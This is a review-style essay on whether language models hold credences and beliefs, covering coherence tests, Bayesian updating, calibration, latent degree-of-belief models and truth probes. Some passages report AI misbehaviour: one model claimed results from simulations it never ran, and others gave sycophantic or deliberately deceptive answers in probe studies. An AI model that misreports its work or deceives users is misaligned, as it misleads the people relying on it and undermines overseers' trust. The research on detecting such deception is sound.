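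An agent that answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.5 on that sum but exactly 0 on another, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), so passing one test may mean very little. Matta and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence scores that are nearly always close to 1. They used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of Fight Club born?" If we tell a model that the director was David Fincher, the remaining question is easier, so its confidence should not fall. The near-certain scores broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, because they had little room to differ. Sampling frequencies from the same model, a version of Qwen, broke it on 31%. The near-certain scores did badly on another test, in which the model stated its confidence in several competing answers to one question. Their total differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

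As Matta and colleagues explain, a failed test could mean that the model's credences are incoherent, that the number does not measure them, or both. Comparing two measures on one model helps to distinguish these possibilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, with its written reasoning switched off, 160 items that each had three possible labels. In some items, the model had to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied, and whether it was true that it did not. The model's probabilities for these two claims should add up to 1.

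| Measure | Average distance of the total from 1 | Typical direction |
|---|---|---|
| First token, "yes" against "no" | 0.293 | too low |
| Stated probability | 0.122 | too high |

By the first-token measure, which is close to Hofweber and colleagues' formula, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The stated probabilities came closer to coherence and erred in the opposite direction, so at least some of the failure must come from the measures and not from any credence behind them. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a system built to return probabilities instead of text. Its totals missed 1 by only 0.064, although its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

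Newer models do much better when they can reason. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability, which connects the probability of an event with its probabilities in each of several cases. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how reliable some of them have been. The correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the probability of closure must be:

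0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had larger gaps, equivalent to about 6.5 points for probabilities near 50%. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's persisted. In every model, answers with a large gap were also further from the truth than coherent answers, typically two to five times as far.

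These models had all the relevant evidence in front of them, so they could be coherent by doing the same calculation correctly each time, without any lasting credence about the plant. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, instead used forecasts, where a model has to rely on what it learned in training. They asked three somewhat older models about related events, such as a film reaching different scores on a review site, and looked for Dutch books. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers allowed a guaranteed loss in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked the questions in one dialogue, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

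Each chat is a separate instance of the model, so a single instance may be coherent even if the model is not. But an instance can see its earlier answers and choose later ones to fit them, so its coherence may begin only once it has written down its first probability.

### Updating on evidence

A model could pass all these tests and still ignore evidence. In Cheeseman's medical example, Bayes' rule requires a program to raise its credence in streptococcus from 0.01 to 0.7 after the laboratory observations. A program that stayed at 0.01 could still have coherent credences both before and after the observations.

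Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms of updating do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that does not perceive anything. This seems too strict for an instance of a model, since a laboratory report in its context window can serve as evidence much as it does for a doctor who reads it.

Filbry and colleagues tested updating in an artificial world with eight invented classes of protein and six experiments. They gave the models the starting probabilities, the exact chances of each result and the results so far, and asked how likely each class now was. Models that had to answer without reasoning did badly. By the end, they gave the right class over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Recent models came close to the exact answers when they could reason. In a harder version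 that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified what it needed to do but reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and performed about as well as the Bayesian program.

A model can also follow Bayes' rule exactly and reach a poor conclusion. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates departed from Bayes' rule. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks, which suggests that the models' probabilities were wrong to begin with. Suppose a program puts the chance of seeing the laboratory observations without streptococcus at 0.5 instead of 0.004. Bayes' rule then gives streptococcus a probability of 0.018, when the correct figure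 is 0.7. A program that jumped to "probably streptococcus" would be closer. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, likewise traced most of the deviations in a test with biased coins to poor starting probabilities.

### Calibration

Evaluations of confidence usually measure calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the claims to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.7 are true.

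Calibration does not guarantee coherence. A model might give rain a probability of 0.7 on each of ten Mondays and dry weather a probability of 0.7 on each of ten Tuesdays. If it rains on seven of the Mondays and stays dry on seven of the Tuesdays, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The model might also have given dry weather 0.7 on the Mondays, making its probabilities for each Monday add up to 1.4, but the test would not reveal this. Matta and colleagues add that a model can be calibrated and uninformative. If it is right 70% of the time overall, it can achieve calibration by giving 0.7 to every answer, including those it always gets wrong.

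Coherence does not guarantee calibration. A model with a credence of 0.99 that Rome is the capital of France, and 0.01 that it is not, obeys the laws of probability. If it is just as sure of many other falsehoods, it can still be coherent while being almost always wrong.

### How much incoherence is too much?

People break the laws of probability too, and we still describe them as more or less sure of things, which is a good reason not to demand perfect coherence from language models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. People can also update well. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people with two language models on a task about doctors and nurses and found that both came close to Bayes' rule, although the order of the questions affected the models more.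 But the comparison with people does not establish that language models have credences, since the models may make similar errors for different reasons.

A credence is useful partly because we can infer others from it. If a robot's credence in rain is 0.3, we expect its credence in dry weather to be about 0.7. The word "credence" becomes useless when such inferences regularly fail, or when two wordings of one claim produce numbers as different as those for two unrelated claims. The sum of two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differs from 1 by a third on average. The first-token figure of 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B is not much better, although its errors were mostly in one direction, so a researcher could partly correct for them. With GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap of 1.5 percentage points, most inferences would still hold.

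The tolerable error also depends on the decision. In the earlier example, the first person should take an umbrella whenever their credence in rain is above 0.2, so an error of 1.5 percentage points in a credence of about 0.3 doesn't change what they should do. With a belief threshold of 0.99, the same error could determine whether a model believes a claim outright.

Even if a model's probabilities somewhat violate the laws of probability, they could still count as credences if they predicted what the model does. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models often bet against their own confident predictions, but *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a single number predicts many of the choices that highly capable models make.

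## One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

A person may say "60%" on Monday and "70%" on Tuesday because each answer reflects the same belief imperfectly. Smolin and Wilder applied this idea to language models. They gave each model sixteen prompts about the same case and tested whether a single hidden number could account for all the answers, rather than treating any one answer as the model's credence.

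### The hidden number

Take a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, and let z be the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient has it. Nobody can observe z directly, so Smolin and Wilder infer it from the answers with the help of two assumptions:

z ~ P(η)

aⱼ given z ~ Fⱼ(z), independently for each j

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution". Under the first assumption, z varies between patients according to a distribution P, and the researchers estimate its shape η. Under the second, the answer aⱼ to prompt j depends on z and on chance, and Fⱼ gives the probability of each possible answer. Since chance affects each answer separately, z has to account for everything the answers have in common.

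When a prompt asks for a probability, the model's figures scatter around an average of z, which gives z its scale. When a prompt asks for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, the formula is:

logit Pr(aⱼ = yes, given z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and are the same for every patient. The model says yes half the time when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and this value of z is its threshold for that decision. The slope βⱼ determines how sharply its choices change around the threshold. With a threshold of 1/3, for example, the chance of a yes is:

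| z | Slope of 3 | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Because βⱼ is positive, the link between belief and choice is monotone, meaning that a higher z never makes a yes less likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could account for any set of answers. For example, if a model answers yes, no, yes, yes at random, we can encode its answers as 0.1011, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and define Fⱼ to return the jth digit after the decimal point. The number then reproduces all four answers without reflecting any opinion about the patient.

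This trick fails if the number has to predict unseen answers. But even a number that predicts well might not be a degree of belief. It could be a code for types of patient, where the model screens types 1 and 3 but not type 2. A monotone link excludes such codes, because z must affect every choice as growing confidence in the disease would. Smolin and Wilder took this condition from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier study that Wilder also worked on. The study proves that the condition holds for a broad class of agents that only roughly maximize expected utility.

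### Patients, werewolves and survey experiments

Nine models took part, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder gave them 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease: the model reads the profile of a real patient from a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or known high blood pressure, and decides whether to recommend screening.
- Werewolf: in this game, most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The model reads what one innocent player knows partway through a game between language models, and judges whether a particular other player is a werewolf.
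- Social experiments: the model reads the materials of a survey experiment and forecasts which of two conditions produced the higher average answer. In one experiment, people read a news item about either rising share prices or the Verizon phone network, then rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year.

Three of the sixteen prompts ask how likely something is: one asks for a number, one for a choice between phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice between ranges of probability. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One of these gives no rule for making it, and the remaining twelve form four matched triplets. Here is one triplet for a patient who has the disease with probability p:

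| Instruction | When to say yes |
|---|---|
| Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p is at least 1/3 |
| Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise | 2p − (1 − p) > 0, so p > 1/3 |
| Treat missing a case as twice as costly as screening a healthy patient | 2p > 1 − p, so p > 1/3 |

An agent that maximizes expected points should say yes to all three if its credence is 0.4 and no to all three if its credence is 0.25. In the other triplets the bet gains 4, 9 or 19 points, which lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%.

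### How well one number predicts the rest

Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas on about four fifths of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of case pairs that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with a model's overall capability.

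A second hidden number added almost nothing, and neither did more flexible monotone curves. The second number should have helped if the decisions had also depended on something else that varied between patients, such as how much harm a missed diagnosis would do.

A harder test is to predict a kind of decision that the researchers did not use to fit the formula. For this they used one formula for all the triplets:

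logit Pr(aⱼ = yes, given z) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τⱼ))

Here τⱼ is the threshold that the instruction implies, and α and β no longer depend on the prompt. They fitted the formula to two of the three framings and predicted the third, for example bets from decisions about thresholds and costs. They did the same with three domains, and then changed framing and domain at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked nearly all the decisions correctly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions lost much more accuracy for weaker models, so an observer would need examples of each kind of decision to predict what those models would do.

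One question, which asked for a probability, also measured z well. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Predictive power here means concordance above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, for example, the percentage would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For weaker models, the stated probability was a noticeably poorer guide. The models reasoned in writing before stating a probability, as they did before every other answer.

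Weaker models also responded differently to versions of a decision that should be equivalent. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another framing. For example, a model might recommend screening under the cost instruction whenever z is above 0.3, but accept the matching bet only above 0.6. At a z of 0.5, it would recommend screening and decline the bet. An observer who knows both thresholds can predict both choices from z, even though they look contradictory. Smolin and Wilder conclude that such a model can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. They add that reluctance to bet might just be risk aversion. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

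A simple program could also pass all these tests by calculating a risk score from a patient's age and medical history and comparing it with whatever threshold the instructions implied. The results therefore show that a degree of belief predicts capable models' answers well in one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. To conclude that the models have beliefs, we would also have to accept the interpretationist view that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behavior well.

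### When stated confidence and action diverge

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* reported much worse results for seven models from 2024 and 2025. In its first experiment, the models gave their confidence in future events, such as a leading AI company earning at least $100 billion in 2027. A separate prompt then gave them a market probability for the same event, 0.454 in this case, and asked them to bet. A model with a credence of 0.7 should bet on yes at that price. Each model chose the side favored by its earlier confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually chose the other side. The models did not have this problem when betting on a fair coin, so they could do the task.

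Since the market price appeared only in the second prompt, the models may have changed their minds when they saw it. This would explain smaller bets but not reversed ones. If a model's credence moves from 0.7 part of the way towards a price of 0.454, it is still above the price, and the model should still bet on yes. Small random changes could reverse a bet when the first estimate was close to the price, but they would not put a model on the wrong side most of the time. When the researchers changed the instructions about how to value money, each model mostly bet on the same sides as before, with a correlation of about 0.9. The models may therefore have been acting on something stable that the confidence figures did not measure.

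Another experiment in the same study makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they stood by them. A model that acts on its confidence should stand by the answers it is surer of. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, the rank correlation between confidence and standing firm was 0.64 when confidence was measured by how often repeated attempts gave the same answer, but −0.89 when it was measured from token probabilities. Whether the model appears to act on its beliefs therefore depends on how we measure its confidence.

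*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* found a smaller gap. It tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% probability of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients have the disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. This happened to some extent in all 16 combinations of model and task. But for GPT-5 with more reasoning, adding its decisions to its stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by only about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. Choices clearly moved the wrong way as the stated probability rose in only one combination. These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, in which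 the stated probability was also a good but incomplete summary.

The task matters as well. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or decline it. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one incurred a stated penalty, and declining earned nothing. By the same calculation as for a belief threshold, a model facing a 100-point penalty should answer only if its confidence is at least about 0.99. The models almost never declined, even when the questions were very hard and the penalties high. One of them was DeepSeek V3.2, also among Smolin and Wilder's nine. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, only 18% of its choices were the ones its stated confidence called for.

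This is a serious fault in a system that people rely on, but it is weak evidence that the models lack credences. If a model answers at every level of confidence, we can't infer its confidence from the fact that it answered, and training may have made it reluctant to decline however unsure it is. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to choose which contracts to take on and to estimate their chances of success. The models' choices were approximately rational given their estimates, so models can act on confidence in their own abilities when the choice takes a different form.

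Differences between models explain part of the disagreement, because more capable models did better even when Smolin and Wilder used the same tasks and measures throughout. But capability doesn't explain all of it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent with its token probabilities than the much smaller Gemma 2 9B in the experiment where researchers challenged both correct and incorrect answers.

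The studies also use different standards. In their main test, Smolin and Wilder infer a separate threshold for each decision from the model's own past choices, while Wang and colleagues calculate it from the stated penalty. A model that accepts 2:1 bets only when z is above 0.6 can do well by the first standard and badly by the second. To separate the effects of model, task and measure, researchers would have to run the same recent models on both the screening decisions and the prediction market, with the same measure of confidence.

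### Model or instance

So far z has been the belief of "the model", but each answer came from a particular instance, with its own prompt and its own written reasoning. To find out how much the reasoning mattered, Smolin and Wilder ran a branching experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each domain and proceeded as follows:

1. They asked the model to reason about the case, for example about how likely a certain player was to be a werewolf, and sampled five separate pieces of reasoning.
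2. They continued each piece five times, asking for a numerical probability each time. This gave 25 answers per case, or 750 per model and domain.
3. They calculated how much of the variation between the answers to one case came from differences between the five pieces of reasoning.

The share was typically about half. If one line of reasoning led to answers around 0.2 and another to answers around 0.5, instances that had followed different lines did differ from each other. The first prompt did not ask for a number, but the model could still write one, and later answers may sometimes have repeated it.

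In a second version, they put all sixteen prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin, but the latter still predicted a good deal. Instances of one model therefore share much of what they believe, presumably because they have the same weights and see the same case, and they diverge as they reason. Even a single instance's credence was not entirely fixed, since the other half of the variation arose after it had finished its first piece of reasoning.

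### Threads and personas

Philosophers have asked the same question about the apparent minds of language models in general. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", and that these agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not abstract models or pieces of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. The model is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one conversation on several servers and use one chip for many conversations at once.

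That leaves the instance, but a chat service may switch to another model partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin disagree. As a model processes text, it stores internal results for each token and uses them to produce later ones. Some of these results never appear in the text. When Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the line had begun. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit" instead.

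The same would apply to an unstated belief. If an instance playing Werewolf has begun to suspect Jamie but has not written this down, a different model that takes over the game has to form its own opinion from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two successive minds. When the same model moves to another server, it can reconstruct almost exactly the same internal states by rereading the text, so they see much less reason to count two minds.

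Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the possibility that beliefs belong to a persona, a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values that a model can adopt repeatedly. One is the helpful assistant, and another is the malicious character that can appear after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. A user can sometimes get an instance to switch character mid-conversation, and its earlier answers may then be a poor guide to its later ones. If beliefs belong to personas, the believer might be a persona within one conversation, or the same persona wherever the model adopts it. Beckmann and Butlin think neither view is easy to dismiss.

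Smolin and Wilder's method could help test these proposals. Researchers could infer z from the assistant's answers about a patient, then compare how well z predicts the malicious character's answers about the same patient and the assistant's answers in another conversation. The branching experiment varied only the reasoning, so its results cannot distinguish between the persona and instance proposals.

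Whether a belief belongs to the instance or the model affects what counts as lying. Suppose an instance concludes with credence 0.8 that Jamie is a werewolf, while the average over many lines of reasoning is 0.4. The instance then tells the other players that Jamie is probably innocent. The statement contradicts the speaker's belief if the belief belongs to the instance, but matches it if the belief belongs to the model and we take the average as the model's credence.

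## Beliefs read from a model's internal activity

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers alone. This method is less reliable if the model hides its beliefs, so other researchers look for them in its internal activity, where a lie and an honest mistake might look different.

### How a truth probe works

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of numbers, called its activation. To build a probe for truth, researchers proceed as follows:

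1. They collect sentences whose truth they know, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom".
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activation of its last word at one layer. Information only flows forwards through the sentence, so the activation of the first word cannot reflect what comes later.
3. They adjust the probe until its output is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. The model itself does not change, and the probe receives only the activations, never the sentences.

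The simplest probe is linear:

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The second formula turns the score s into a number p between 0 and 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose h has only two, (2, 1), and training has produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. Then s = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Researchers call w a truth direction because p rises as the activation moves in that direction.

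Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* why p may not be the model's credence. Someone could forecast share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always mistaken. The forecasts would be accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle would not believe them. Training similarly rewards a probe for matching the labels, however it uses the activations to do so.

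### Early probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on statements about several topics and found that they worked well on a topic left out of the training. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30B, accuracy on a new topic ranged from 69% to 97%, although the best figure was for capitals, which overlapped heavily with the training data. On scientific facts, accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. But when they negated these sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. We would expect this if the probes partly ignored the negation. Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

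The choice of layer may cause part of this problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts classified negated facts almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but did well on them in the middle layers. The choice of layer cannot be the whole explanation, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of an older model.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

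In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), set out what a better probe should look for. They propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. They preferred internal evidence partly because language models did little besides produce text, a reason that has weakened now that models work as agents. They also preferred it because researchers can read and alter every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain, and that reason still holds.

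Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. A probe that does little better than guessing about capital cities fails. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why models succeed at tasks, and a state that is usually wrong about easy questions cannot do that. But the test is limited to settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A highly accurate probe may be detecting one of these instead of truth.

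Coherence means that the readings respect logic and meaning. A probe fails if it gives high values to both a sentence and its negation, or very different values to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It also fails if it works on two sentences separately but not when "and" joins them. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the values for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

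Coherence alone, though, proves little. Collin Burns and colleagues developed a way to train probes without labels, by requiring the values for a sentence and its negation to add up to 1 and to be far apart. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, one probe gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones, whether or not they were true. These values are almost perfectly coherent, but the probe was right only 55% of the time.

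Uniformity means that the same method of reading works across subjects. A probe trained on statements about cities fails this requirement if it does not work on statements about numbers, or if truth about numbers lies in the opposite direction. Without uniformity, nobody could trust a probe on questions people can't already answer, where it would be most useful. If a model instead tracked the truth by many separate mechanisms, Herrmann and Levinstein would allow that it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single belief-like representation.

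Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its answers. Researchers can test this by altering the state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, and researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that state. If such changes never affect its answers, the state fails the condition. The uncle's reversed predictions also fail, because he buys shares based on his original predictions. Use is the hardest condition to test because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two models write different things.

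### Results on all four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four. They trained linear probes on the activations passed between layers and on individual attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguished truth from falsehood strongly |
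| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across domains |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behavior |

The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, under some standard philosophical accounts of belief, language models can have beliefs. One of these accounts is a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays.

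A probe's uniformity depends on how varied its training data is. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. None of them worked on sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user; they scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single probe did well on every domain only when its training data included all of them.

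To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. But a user's claim to hold a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that the user's answer to a mathematical question is correct, so the model's belief may have changed. If it did, a probe that detects no falsehood is right. The combined probe's success does not show that the switches were lies, because a probe trained on examples of switching may have learned to recognize switching.

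### Whether the model uses what a probe detects

In other experiments from 2026, Ying and colleagues found less favorable results for use. Pushing activations along a direction specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers compared with incorrect ones. Pushing them along the general direction, which best satisfied uniformity, made the model slightly worse on this measure of use.

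Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this problem in more detail. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took an existing truth probe. A tool called a sparse autoencoder let them approximate each activation as a sum of features, where feature i has a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ. The probe's score, apart from the constant, is then approximately:

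w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + ...

They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each direction matched the probe's, and again by how strongly a small change in each affected the choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were among the top 200 on both lists. The researchers then removed features from the model's activity and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
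|---|---|
| on both lists | 13% to 27% |
| high on the probe's list only | 6% |
| chosen at random | 1% |

The features that mattered only to the probe changed its score considerably but left most answers unchanged. The shared features clearly influenced the model's answers, so the experiment does not show that everything the probe detected was irrelevant to them. A feature whose direction matches the probe's still contributes little to the score if its strength is usually close to zero. When the researchers took strength into account in selecting features, those features changed 17.6% of answers.

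These changes did not make the model more truthful. In one test with 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The features therefore influence the answer, but they could just as well reflect a general tendency to say "True".

Some interventions had no useful effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports on a probe that told true premises from false ones in the model Minerva-7B with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction restored the correct answer in none of 25 cases where the model had suppressed it, while removing the direction associated with the false answer restored it in 11. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly from a model's activations, but pushing along its direction with increasing strength had no consistent effect. A model that never answered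 truthfully when dealing with a rival still never did so in 1,000 attempts at each strength. Such failures are evidence against the role of a particular direction, but they don't show that the model makes no use of the truth, because it may represent the same information in several places.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success. It defines beliefs by their role in guiding behavior and does not look for truth. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions accompanied by a false suggestion, such as that the capital of France is New York. While a model reasoned, they inserted its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which then described each state in words. The more often "Paris" appeared in these descriptions, the more dominant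 they considered the belief that Paris is the capital.

Next they took a state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. This shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, where chance would give 50%, though such a shift does not necessarily change the final answer. It is also unclear whether this strengthened a belief, since adding a pattern for "New York" might only make those words more likely. They did find that dominance reflects more than whether a name is mentioned, because a false suggestion changed it much more than a neutral sentence containing the same name. However, they did not make that comparison for the added states.

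### Leitgeb's stability theory

A probe's value for one sentence does not show how that sentence fits with everything else the model accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, try to measure this with Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory. It requires a credence to stay above the belief threshold t when the agent supposes anything else that it does not reject:

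P is stable if and only if Pr(P given x) > t for every x, other than P, that the agent does not disbelieve.

This offers a way to avoid the lottery paradox. Suppose an agent has not ruled out that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. If the winner is one of those two, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is only 1/2. The agent therefore has no stable belief that ticket 1 will lose, despite a credence of 0.999.

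Leitgeb's condition treats a belief that fails once in the same way as one that fails almost always. Dies and colleagues instead calculate graded stability, written γ (gamma):

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of all statements x)

Both counts cover the statements other than P that the model does not disbelieve. Their example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the model does not disbelieve any of these five statements, one of which concerns an invented city:

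| Statement x | Pr(Paris is in France given x) | Pr(Oslo is in Norway given x) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | not counted | 0.93 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.95 | not counted |
| Surat is in India | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Graded stability | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The belief about Oslo is less stable, although both beliefs are equally strong when considered alone.

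### How the probe defines belief

Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The statements were about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. For each statement, a probe returned probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither". The researchers had used statements about invented things to train the probe on "neither". They counted a statement as a belief if "true" had the highest probability, and as suspended judgment if "neither" did. To estimate Pr(P given x), they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P." and applied a similar probe to its activations.

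The probe therefore defines what the model believes and sets the threshold, the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs. With three categories, the threshold can be barely above 1/3, far lower than most philosophers would accept for outright belief. A different probe could yield different beliefs, a different threshold and different stabilities from the same model. A simpler kind of probe produced probabilities that were less coherent and predicted behavior less consistently.

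In the three-valued logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" can never be more likely to be true than P itself. The threshold is defined so that it equals the weakest belief's probability of "true". If the probabilities were coherent, no conditional probability for that belief could exceed the threshold, and its stability would be 0 whatever it was about. Graded stability therefore partly measures the strength of a belief, and strength alone predicted 39% to 47% of the variation in stability.

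| Domain | Typical stability | Typical distance from coherence |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 0.015 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.71 | 0.052 |
| Word meanings | 0.74 | 0.062 |

The last column gives the typical change needed in each probability to make the set coherent. For cities, it is 1.5 percentage points. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements were exactly coherent. Stability depends on which side of a threshold a probability falls, so even these small adjustments can change it.

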